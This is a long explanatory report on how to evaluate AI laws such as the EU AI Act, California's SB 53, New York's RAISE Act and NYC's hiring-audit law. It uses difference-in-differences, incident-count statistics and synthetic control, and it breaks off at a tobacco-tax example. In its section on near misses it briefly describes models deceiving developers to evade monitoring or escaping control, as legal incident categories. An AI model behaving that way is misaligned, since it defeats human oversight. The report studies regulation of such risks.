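# Learning Which AI Regulatory Regimes Work from a Handful of Cases

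## Which AI regimes differ, and why is it hard to tell which works?

An AI regulatory regime is a jurisdiction's rules on artificial intelligence and how its authorities enforce them. The European Union adopted a comprehensive AI statute in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at the few companies that train the most capable models, and the United Kingdom and several Asian governments have taken other approaches. Legislators elsewhere want to know which of these regimes reduce harm, and what they cost. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

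Existing AI regimes are hard to evaluate because most are very new and several of their main provisions do not yet apply.

### What the regimes require

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It also lists "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring exams, and the Act puts special duties on the companies that build or use systems for these purposes. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, describes two tiers of duties for their providers. Providers of models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers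 of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller models designated by the EU's AI Office, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

The timetable has changed. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to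 White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing (2025, updated October 2026).

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train general models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the official digest, reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page, a large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to the risks of its frontier models and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.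 The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of California's text. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, note that New York, unlike California, creates a new office to receive the companies' reports and adds no whistleblower protections. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, follows the same template, but it is the only one of the three laws that makes large developers pass an independent audit every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

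| Rules | Whom they bind | Date of effect | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: bans | Companies and public bodies that supply or use the banned systems | February 2025 (eight bans); 2 December 2026 (the ninth) | Mainly national authorities, since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers of such models | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market before then | European Commission's AI Office, since August 2026 |
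| EU AI Act: transparency | Providers and users of chatbots and content generators | August 2026; December 2026 for some older generators | Mainly national authorities |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 (stand-alone systems) and August 2028 (AI inside regulated products) | Mainly national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | January 2026 | State attorney general |
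| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, under the same thresholds | January 2027 | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | State attorney general |

So in December 2026 only one of the three state laws is in force, and it is eleven months old. Even in the EU, rules may have no active enforcer on the dates in the table. Data Protection Report (2026), another legal blog, notes that national enforcement can begin in practice only once a member state has set up its market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale.

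The rules differ even more outside the EU and the United States. They are described here as first adopted, and later amendments may have changed the details. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses. The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees the law. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and sets no fines. China's interim measures of 2023 bind companies that offer generative AI to the public, and the Cyberspace Administration leads enforcement. The United Kingdom's white paper of 2023 proposed no new statute and left AI to the regulators that already oversee each sector.

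### How few rules there are to study

US states passed many AI laws in 2025, but the count overstates how much there is to learn from them. In evaluation, each law would be a treatment, the rule or change of rule whose effect someone wants to estimate. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that states had enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced by 21 November. Sixty-five of the 136 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or spread them. Nineteen governed only the public sector's own use of AI, and another 26 imposed no mandates, for instance because they set up a study committee.

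That leaves 26 laws, or 19 percent, with mandates on private companies that develop or deploy AI. The number shrinks again on inspection. MultiState classes only four of them as broad mandates on developers. One is SB 53. Another, also from California, stops defendants from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and a third does not start until 2027. The only broad mandate on deployers is a Utah bill that extends the life of an older law, while Colorado put off its more ambitious statute before it took effect. Most of the remaining 21 are narrow. Oregon's reserves nursing titles for humans. (New York's RAISE Act missed the count, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December.)

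Ideally, a researcher would compare several states that have the same rule with similar states that lack it. The closest match on MultiState's list is a group of health insurance laws in Maryland, Nebraska and Texas that restrict the use of algorithms to refuse treatment, but even these laws differ. Nebraska forbids using an algorithm as the sole basis for a refusal on grounds of medical necessity, Texas forbids automated systems from making the adverse decision at all, and Maryland adds performance reviews and audits. The researcher therefore has three related rules to study, each with only one state as an example.

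There are also few regulated companies for frontier models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, from two developers, and around fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true figures are probably higher because developers publish little about their training runs, but nobody thinks they are in the hundreds.

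### What the effect of a rule means

One of the small laws on MultiState's list makes the logic of evaluation easier to follow. In 2025 Maine barred businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable customer to think it was a person, unless the business clearly discloses the truth. The Maine law is the treatment. The outcome is the measured quantity that the rule is meant to change. Here it could be the number of customers in every hundred who know, after a chat, that they were talking to software. Suppose that surveys put this number at 10 in the year before the law and 14 in the year after. (These figures are invented.)

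Some of the rise of 4 might have happened without the law, because customers everywhere may have become better at spotting chatbots. The law's effect is the difference between 14 and the number Maine would have recorded that year without it. No survey can measure that second number, called the counterfactual, because Maine did pass the law.

States also don't adopt laws at random. If a newspaper in Maine had exposed a shop whose chatbot posed as a human assistant, the scandal might have pushed legislators to pass the state's chatbot law and also made customers more suspicious. Something that affects both the adoption of a rule and the outcome is called a confounder, and a careless analyst will mistake its influence for the effect of the rule.

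The simplest attempt to fill in the counterfactual is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the regulated group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. Suppose that a neighbouring state with no such law went from 10 to 12:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine (regulated) | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Comparison state | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| **Estimated effect** | | | **2** |

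The estimated effect is (14 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 2 points. This assumes that without the law, Maine would have gained 2 points, as its neighbour did, and ended at 12. The two states do not need to start at the same level. If the neighbour had gone from 7 to 9, the estimate would still be 2, because the method compares changes, so permanent gaps between the states do not affect the result.

What the method does need is that both states would have changed alike had Maine done nothing. When that fails, the error passes straight into the answer:

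estimate = true effect + (Maine's change without the law − the comparison state's change)

If the newspaper scandal alone would have lifted Maine by 4 points, the true effect of the law is zero and the whole estimate of 2 is error. If Maine would have gained 5 points without the law, the law did harm, with a true effect of −1, but the estimate is still 2. Two states that moved together for many years are better candidates for comparison, but their history can't show whether the estimate is right, because the scandal happened in the same year the effect is measured.

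The same reasoning applies to SB 53, with more at stake. A natural outcome to measure would be the number of large developers that publish a safety framework. But twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, more than a year before California acted, and CSIS finds that major developers already carry out many of the measures that the new laws require. It also finds that the most demanding bills failed, among them California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. This makes the effect of such laws very hard to measure. If legislatures mostly enact what companies are doing already, companies would have behaved in much the same way without the law, and its effect on published frameworks may be small even when compliance looks excellent.

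Counting incidents instead can miss those that a law does not cover. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law, SB 53, did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI. A tally of only the incidents that SB 53 covers would omit that hack.

### Why thousands of firms make only one test

With so few regimes to compare, collecting more data inside each one helps less than one would expect. A survey could cover all the chatbots used by Maine's thousands of businesses, but the state's law applied to every business at the same moment, so its effects are hard to separate from those of everything else that happened in Maine that year.

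Two sources of noise are at work. Businesses differ from one another, and a larger sample averages those differences away. The state as a whole also has good and bad years, from a scandal, a recession or a new school programme, and these move all its businesses together. Let s be the typical size of the differences between businesses, S the typical size of the statewide swings, and n the number of businesses surveyed in each state and year. Difference-in-differences combines four averages, two states in two years. If the swings are independent of each other, the variance of the estimate is

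4 × (S² + s²/n)

If s = 10 points and S = 1 point, a survey of 100 businesses gives a variance of 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 and a standard error, its square root, of about 2.8 points. With 10,000 businesses the standard error drops to about 2.0, but adding more businesses can never bring it below 2.0 because n does not affect S. An estimated effect of 2 points is then no larger than the error expected from ordinary statewide chance variation.

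Worse, with one regulated state and one comparison state, the data contain no information about how big S is, because a statewide swing in the year of the law looks exactly like an effect of the law. Software that treats the 10,000 businesses as independent tests in effect assumes that S is zero, and its reported standard error of 0.2 makes the result look overwhelming. Data from more states, or from more years without a new law, would show how much the outcome varies on its own.

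Data on individual firms can still show whether large and small businesses responded differently, or whether the firms that complied were those whose customers learned the truth. Such findings make a causal explanation more or less plausible, but they do not increase the number of laws studied.

### Why comparing whole regimes cannot separate their parts

Suppose someone overcame these problems and showed that large developers behave more safely under the Illinois regime than under New York's. (The same companies fall under both laws, which is a problem in itself.) The audits could explain the difference, but so could other features of the laws. Illinois also requires an anonymous internal channel for employees' reports, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to the directors, and New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. An emergency management agency administers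 Illinois's law, while New York is building a new office for digital governance. If a is the effect of the audits, w the effect of the whistleblower rules and g the effect of the choice of agency, the comparison measures only the sum a + w + g. An advantage of 3 points would fit equally well with an effect due entirely to the audits, one due entirely to the whistleblower rules, or audits that add 5 points and a choice of agency that subtracts 2.

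Adding California to the comparison helps a little because it protects whistleblowers but does not require audits. However, it also differs in other ways. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, according to CSIS, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. Each extra regime adds one observation and usually at least one more difference whose effect is unknown. The EU is a poor comparison for any of the three because its regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms.

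The effects of a regime's separate rules may not simply add up. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law, including the duty to have a framework. The same audit would have much less to check in a regime without frameworks, so the effect of audits may not be separable from the effects of the other rules.

Enforcement is also part of the bundle, and it is the hardest part to judge from the text of a law. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials a method for analysing the incident and risk reports they receive. Two states could have identical laws but different regimes if one attorney general pursues violations and the other files the reports without acting on them.

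Staggered start dates can partly separate the effect of a rule from the effect of enforcing it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, when the enforcement powers took effect on their own. If companies changed their conduct after that, enforcement would be a plausible cause. But everyone knew the date in advance, and the European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers had already signed the voluntary code of practice for meeting their duties. They may have been responding to the duties themselves, or changing their conduct early because they expected fines, which researchers call an anticipation effect. The models also changed a great deal during those twelve months, which makes the effect of enforcement even harder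 to isolate.

### Three questions inside the word "works"

People who ask whether a regime works may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that answers one may not help answer the others.

Difference-in-differences tests whether a rule had an effect in a particular place. In the Maine example, the law caused a rise of 2 points, if the comparison is fair. That finding covers only one state in one year, and it can be true even if no one knows how the law caused the rise.

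The Maine result might come from the notices that customers read, or from businesses that dropped their chatbots for fear of a lawsuit, leaving only the ones that nobody could mistake for a person. A legislator who wants to keep the law's benefit and reduce its downsides has to know which, but the 2-point figure is the same either way. Finding out takes evidence about the steps between the law and the result, such as what the notices said and how many chatbots disappeared.

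Even a flawless study of Maine's chatbot notice would not settle whether it would work elsewhere, because the effect depends on local conditions that another place may lack. A state where most customers already recognise chatbots has little to gain from a notice. This problem will be more acute for the Illinois audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law will require. If the first audits are shallow, the cause may be a shortage of competent auditors, and a state that adopted the same rule in 2032 could get a quite different result.

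## What should count as success when the worst harms are rare?

An AI law reduces harm only through a chain of steps. Legislators adopt a text, companies comply with it, their compliance changes how they build and release systems, near misses become rarer, and fewer people get hurt. An evaluator can look for results at any of these steps. The early ones are quick to measure but several steps removed from the harm people care about.

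| Link | What to measure | How soon | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Duties, thresholds, penalties | On adoption | Whether anyone obeys or enforces it |
| Compliance | Published frameworks, audits and notices | Months | Whether companies do anything differently |
| Company conduct | Tests before release, security work, cancelled launches | One or more years, often only with inside access | Whether the new conduct makes systems safer |
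| Near misses | Dangerous events that stopped short of injury | Years | Whether events became rarer or only reports did |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries, losses, unfair rejections | Years for common harms, decades for catastrophes | Whether the rule caused the change |

Some harms are common enough to measure directly. Employers who screen applicants with software reject thousands of people a year, so a researcher with their records could detect a change in discrimination fairly soon. The frontier laws target much rarer harms. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

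### What a few quiet years can prove

Suppose five developers work under such a law for four years and no catastrophe occurs. That makes 5 × 4 = 20 developer-years. If each developer has the same annual probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the years are independent, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)²⁰. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before such a quiet record became less than 5 percent likely. The answer is roughly 3 divided by the number of developer-years, a shortcut known as the rule of three:

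3 / 20 = 0.15

Four years without a catastrophe among five developers still allow an annual risk of about 15 percent for each developer (the exact figure is 13.9 percent). At that level, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the five would be more than half every year. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't tell that from the record alone. Lowering the upper limit on the risk to 1 percent would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or sixty years with five developers.

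The same record is even weaker evidence about the law. Suppose each developer's annual risk is 1 percent without the law, and the law either does nothing or halves that risk. The probability of four quiet years is then 82 percent if the law does nothing and 90 percent if it halves the risk, so seeing four quiet years should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the law works.

Serious incidents short of catastrophe are more frequent, but small counts are still hard to interpret. Suppose that without a new law experts would expect six incidents over some period, and only three occur. The law seems to have halved them. If incidents happen independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the probability of three or fewer is

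e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 6²/2 + 6³/6) = e⁻⁶ × 61 ≈ 0.15

A useless law would therefore look this good about 15 percent of the time. To meet the usual 5 percent significance standard, the count would have to fall to one or zero, which would happen only 20 percent of the time even if the law halved the risk. An evaluator would need about twenty expected incidents to have a roughly 80 percent chance of detecting that the law had halved the risk.

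Even this is optimistic, because it treats the six as known. If six is just the number that occurred in the previous period, and the two periods were equally dangerous, three or fewer of the nine total incidents would fall in the second period 25 percent of the time. Incidents may also cluster, since developers use similar methods and one flaw can affect several of them at once. That would make chance swings larger than the Poisson formula implies.

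### Near misses and the reporting problem

Counting near misses is one way to get a larger sample. A near miss might be a case where someone steals model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but the developer recovers them before anyone uses them, or where a model escapes its developer's control for an hour and injures nobody.

SB 53 will capture few such events. It requires reports of four types of "critical safety incident". Two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Only the fourth can count before any harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This narrow definition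 makes it less surprising that the law did not cover the 2026 hack involving OpenAI.

A broader definition would produce more data, but it would not solve a second problem, which is that the number of recorded incidents depends on how many people report:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported

Suppose 40 incidents happen in a year and companies disclose a quarter of them, so 10 are recorded. A new law then makes reporting compulsory and also halves the number of incidents to 20, of which companies report 90 percent, or 18. Recorded incidents rise by 80 percent even though actual incidents fell by half. A difference-in-differences comparison with a state that has no reporting duty does not correct this error, because the share of incidents that companies report there stays the same. The count can also fall while the danger stays the same, because companies that fear fines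 or lawsuits may interpret the definition of an incident narrowly.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by counting events that would become known anyway, such as deaths, or by estimating the share of incidents reported. California lets both developers and the public report incidents, so officials could compare the two lists. If developers report 12 incidents, the public reports 10, and 6 appear on both lists, then developers reported 60 percent of the incidents that the public noticed. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total. That assumption is doubtful because an incident inside a company is both invisible to the public and easy to conceal, so the true number is probably higher.

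Outsiders will not be able to make this comparison, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. Developers usually have 15 days to file them, but must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also summarize the risks from internal use, by default every three months, and these summaries are confidential too. The public can already read developers' safety frameworks and the reports they publish with new models, minus any redactions. Incident figures should follow soon. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, lists the first yearly report on critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027.

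New York's reporting duty begins on the same day. Developers will have 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists what a report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California requires the same four items, so the two states' records will be easier to compare, though a single incident at a large developer may appear in both. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that New York's new oversight office will publish annual reports on industry practices. The article gives no starting year, and these reports need not include incident counts.

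Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but it sets no date for publishing the reports. Reports on high-risk systems will come later, because the rules for those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

None of these schemes has a comparable count of incidents from before its law took effect. Their first counts can serve as a baseline for judging later changes, such as stricter enforcement, but they cannot show whether the original law reduced incidents.

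### Scoring what a law says

The legal text, by contrast, is available immediately, and researchers have begun to score it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the EU. It scores all of each jurisdiction's official AI documents together, not just its best-known law, and ties every score to the provision that supports it. The criteria include whether the documents address serious risks, whether the responsible institutions can carry out their tasks, and what protection people affected by AI receive.

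*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, by a Harvard-led team (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), combines experts' scoring guides with computer analysis of a proposal's text to estimate how strongly it emphasises each of five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analyses 13 documents from bodies such as the EU, the OECD and the UN to find out what these bodies mean by successful AI.

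All three measure only texts. Prabhakar and colleagues state that they do not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes, and Carvão and colleagues do not assess effectiveness. The scores can still help an evaluator describe the treatment, for example by identifying which regimes contain a comparable duty to assess risks. If the evaluator used them as the outcome, the government with the most complete documents would score highest.

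### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, would probably score well on criteria that reward independent audits and public disclosure. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test each tool for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results online and notify candidates that they use the tools.

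The audit compares how often the tool selects different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so under that law an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure.

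A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 student investigators to look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list based largely on where Cornell University's graduates had found work. Posing as job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had both.

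The 95 percent of employers with missing documents were not necessarily breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and several are legal. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may send its notices by email. Other employers may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have hidden the documents somewhere obscure, or may have completed an audit and decided not to publish it.

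Scope matters most. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while the law covers only one, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Wright and colleagues could count the employers that complied but not those that should have, a result they call "null compliance." Among the 391 employers, 18 audits would mean 90 percent compliance if the law covered 20 employers and 6 percent if it covered 300. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

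Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a good reason not to post a bad result. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case.

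Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because one audit can report dozens of ratios and only one has to be low. They also found that 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If a tool selects s of a group's n known applicants, and x further applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from s / (n + x) to (s + x) / (n + x). If the example above had 100 more applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/200 to 140/200. With the men's rate held at 0.5, the impact ratio could be between 0.4 and 1.4. Where audits disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption, compared with 28 percent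 if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The 32 companies came from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had published audits, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, point out. The department had therefore checked only employers that had published something, and none of those that had stayed silent. (The two authors write for DCI Consulting, which sells these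 audits.)

The low number of complaints had reassured officials. Mayuga (2025), the department's head, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had not received many complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new money to acquire any. But when the comptroller's staff placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, and complaints from those who do know may not reach the department, so a low count is very weak evidence of compliance. The department agreed to carry out 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but it declined a recommendation to find out why it received so few complaints.

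Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a particular interest in algorithmic decisions. If more audits appear in 2027, these changes will be one plausible cause, but a score based on the law's text would not reflect them. Nobody yet knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination or increasing it.

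### When an early measure can stand in for harm

For the frontier laws, evaluators will have to rely on early measures, because catastrophes are too rare to count. One candidate is the number of models that outside experts test before release. Let a be the rule's effect on this number, b the change in harm that follows from each extra test, and c the rule's effect on harm by every other route. Then

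effect on harm = a × b + c

A study of compliance can estimate only how much a rule changes what companies do, such as how many tests they run. It is a fair guide to harm if other evidence shows how much that change affects harm and gives reason to think that the rule's other effects on harm are small. Suppose that every ten extra tests prevent one serious incident. A rule that leads to 20 more tests would prevent two, unless it also causes harm in other ways, for instance by leading companies to move staff from security work to paperwork.

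The weak point is b, because it can change once companies try to score well on the measure. When testing is voluntary, the companies that do it mostly want to find flaws. Once a law counts tests, a company can raise its count by ordering the cheapest and easiest ones, with little gain in safety. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Wright and colleagues cite research finding that official air-quality readings were biased where local politicians could influence the location of the monitors. The impact ratios in New York may be biased too, since employers can decide which audits anyone sees.

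Companies find it harder to game a measure they cannot predict, such as the result of a random inspection, or one that someone else records for another purpose, such as insurance claims. Checking early measures in areas where harm is common also helps. For example, a researcher with access to employers' records could compare the published impact ratios for hiring tools with the tools' actual rejection rates. If the two diverge, disclosures about catastrophic risk deserve less trust too, because no one will have the outcome data to check them.

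### Counting the costs

Costs are often easier to observe, but they can be hard to attribute to the rule or even to recognise as costs. Prabhakar and colleagues note, for example, that the price of using an AI system of any given ability fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024. If a rule raised prices by 10 percent, nobody could detect the increase against a fall of that size unless the same product was also sold in an unregulated market.

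Researchers can see a delay within weeks if a company launches a product in one place and holds it back in another, but a delay that the company uses to fix a dangerous flaw is part of the benefit of regulation. They can also see when a company leaves, but not when a company that would have come stays away. Investment figures, including counts of patents and venture deals, may not distinguish money that disappeared from money that went to a neighboring state.

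One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City to comply with Local Law 144, though it used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports caution among other employers. Dropping a tool is a success if it was more biased than the people who replaced it, but a loss if it was faster and fairer. No law requires employers to publish the selection rates of their human recruiters, so outsiders cannot tell which it was.

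Costs also arrive much sooner than the benefits of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a rule costs developers $20 million a year in total, and a catastrophe would cost $1 billion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe across the whole industry by 2 percentage points, say from 4 percent to 2 percent. The $20 million would appear in the companies' accounts in the first year, but it would take 500 years at the 4 percent rate to reach the twenty expected catastrophes needed to detect that halving reliably.

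## How does synthetic control build the missing comparison?

Difference-in-differences depends heavily on the choice of neighbour. In the Maine example, the estimate was 2 points because the comparison state happened to gain 2, and a different neighbour could have changed the result. Synthetic control compares the regulated place with a weighted average of several unregulated ones. The researcher sets the weights so that the average matches the regulated place as closely as possible before the rule begins. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy, using a weighted average of two other Spanish regions as the comparison.

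### A small example

Suppose a state passes an AI rule, and a researcher wants to know whether it slowed the spread of AI among local companies. The researcher builds the comparison from two unregulated states, A and B, called donors. The figures are invented and show the percentage of companies that use AI.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (after the rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated state | 10 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
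| Donor A | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Donor B | 14 | 18 | 22 | 28 |
| Half A, half B | 10 | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| **Gap** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **−3** |

Difference-in-differences gives −2 with A as the neighbour and −4 with B. Before the rule, A, B and the regulated state all rose by exactly 4 points a year, so their trends give no reason to prefer either neighbour. But A and B started from different levels, and in year 4 B, where AI was already common, gained more than A. A fair comparison should probably start from the same level as the regulated state.

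Let w be the weight on A, so that B gets 1 − w. In year 1 the gap between the regulated state and the average is

10 − [6w + 14(1 − w)] = 8w − 4

and it is the same in years 2 and 3. It disappears only when w = 0.5. Half of each donor predicts 23 percent for year 4, the regulated state recorded 20, and the estimated effect of the rule is −3 points.

### The general method

With real data, the researcher first chooses the donor pool, leaving out places that adopted a similar rule or suffered a large shock of their own. The researcher then chooses the predictors, which are characteristics measured before the rule that help forecast the outcome. They usually include earlier values of the outcome itself.

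Write Xₕ for the regulated place's value of predictor h, and Xₕⱼ for donor j's value. The software then looks for the donor weights wⱼ that minimise

distance = √[ Σₕ vₕ × (Xₕ − Σⱼ wⱼXₕⱼ)² ]

subject to two constraints: no weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to one. The numbers vₕ set how much each predictor counts. A common way to choose them is to try many sets and keep the one whose synthetic control best tracks the outcome before the rule. With a long enough series, the researcher can instead fit the weights on the early years and test them on the later ones.

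If Yₜ is the regulated place's outcome in period t and Yⱼₜ is donor j's, the estimate for each period after the rule is

estimated effect = Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

The constraints keep the comparison inside the range of places that exist. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, illustrates this with a study of how German reunification affected West Germany's income per head. The synthetic West Germany is 42 percent Austria, 22 percent the United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent the Netherlands. An ordinary regression on the same data implicitly gives Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain negative weights, so faster growth in Greece would lower the forecast for West Germany. An expert can dispute Austria's place in the synthetic control, but few people ever see the regression's weights because researchers rarely calculate them.

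### Why a matching history helps

The usual justification is a model of the outcome each place would have without the rule:

Yⱼₜ = δₜ + θₜZⱼ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

Here δₜ is a trend that all places share, Zⱼ is the traits the researcher can observe, μⱼ is the traits nobody has measured, and εⱼₜ is temporary noise. θₜ and λₜ are how much the observed and unmeasured traits, respectively, matter in period t. Difference-in-differences is the special case in which λₜ never changes, so an unmeasured trait creates a constant gap between two places and subtraction removes it.

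That is a poor assumption for AI. A hidden trait, such as local managers' willingness to experiment with software, may have made little difference to AI use in 2021 and a lot in 2023. If two states differ by 2 units in the trait and λ rises from 1 to 3, the gap in AI use between them grows by (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 points even without a law.

A synthetic control whose average value of μ equals the regulated place's would avoid this error. Nobody can match μ directly, but an average with the wrong μ should drift away from the regulated place at some point during a long pre-rule period, unless noise hides the drift. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) proves that under this model, if the match is exact, the possible bias shrinks toward zero as the number of pre-rule periods grows relative to the noise. The proof does not apply to a poor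 match, however many periods there are.

### California's tobacco programme

The same paper contains the best-known application. In November 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which took effect in January 1989. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, paid for anti-smoking education and advertising, and led to many local bans on indoor smoking.

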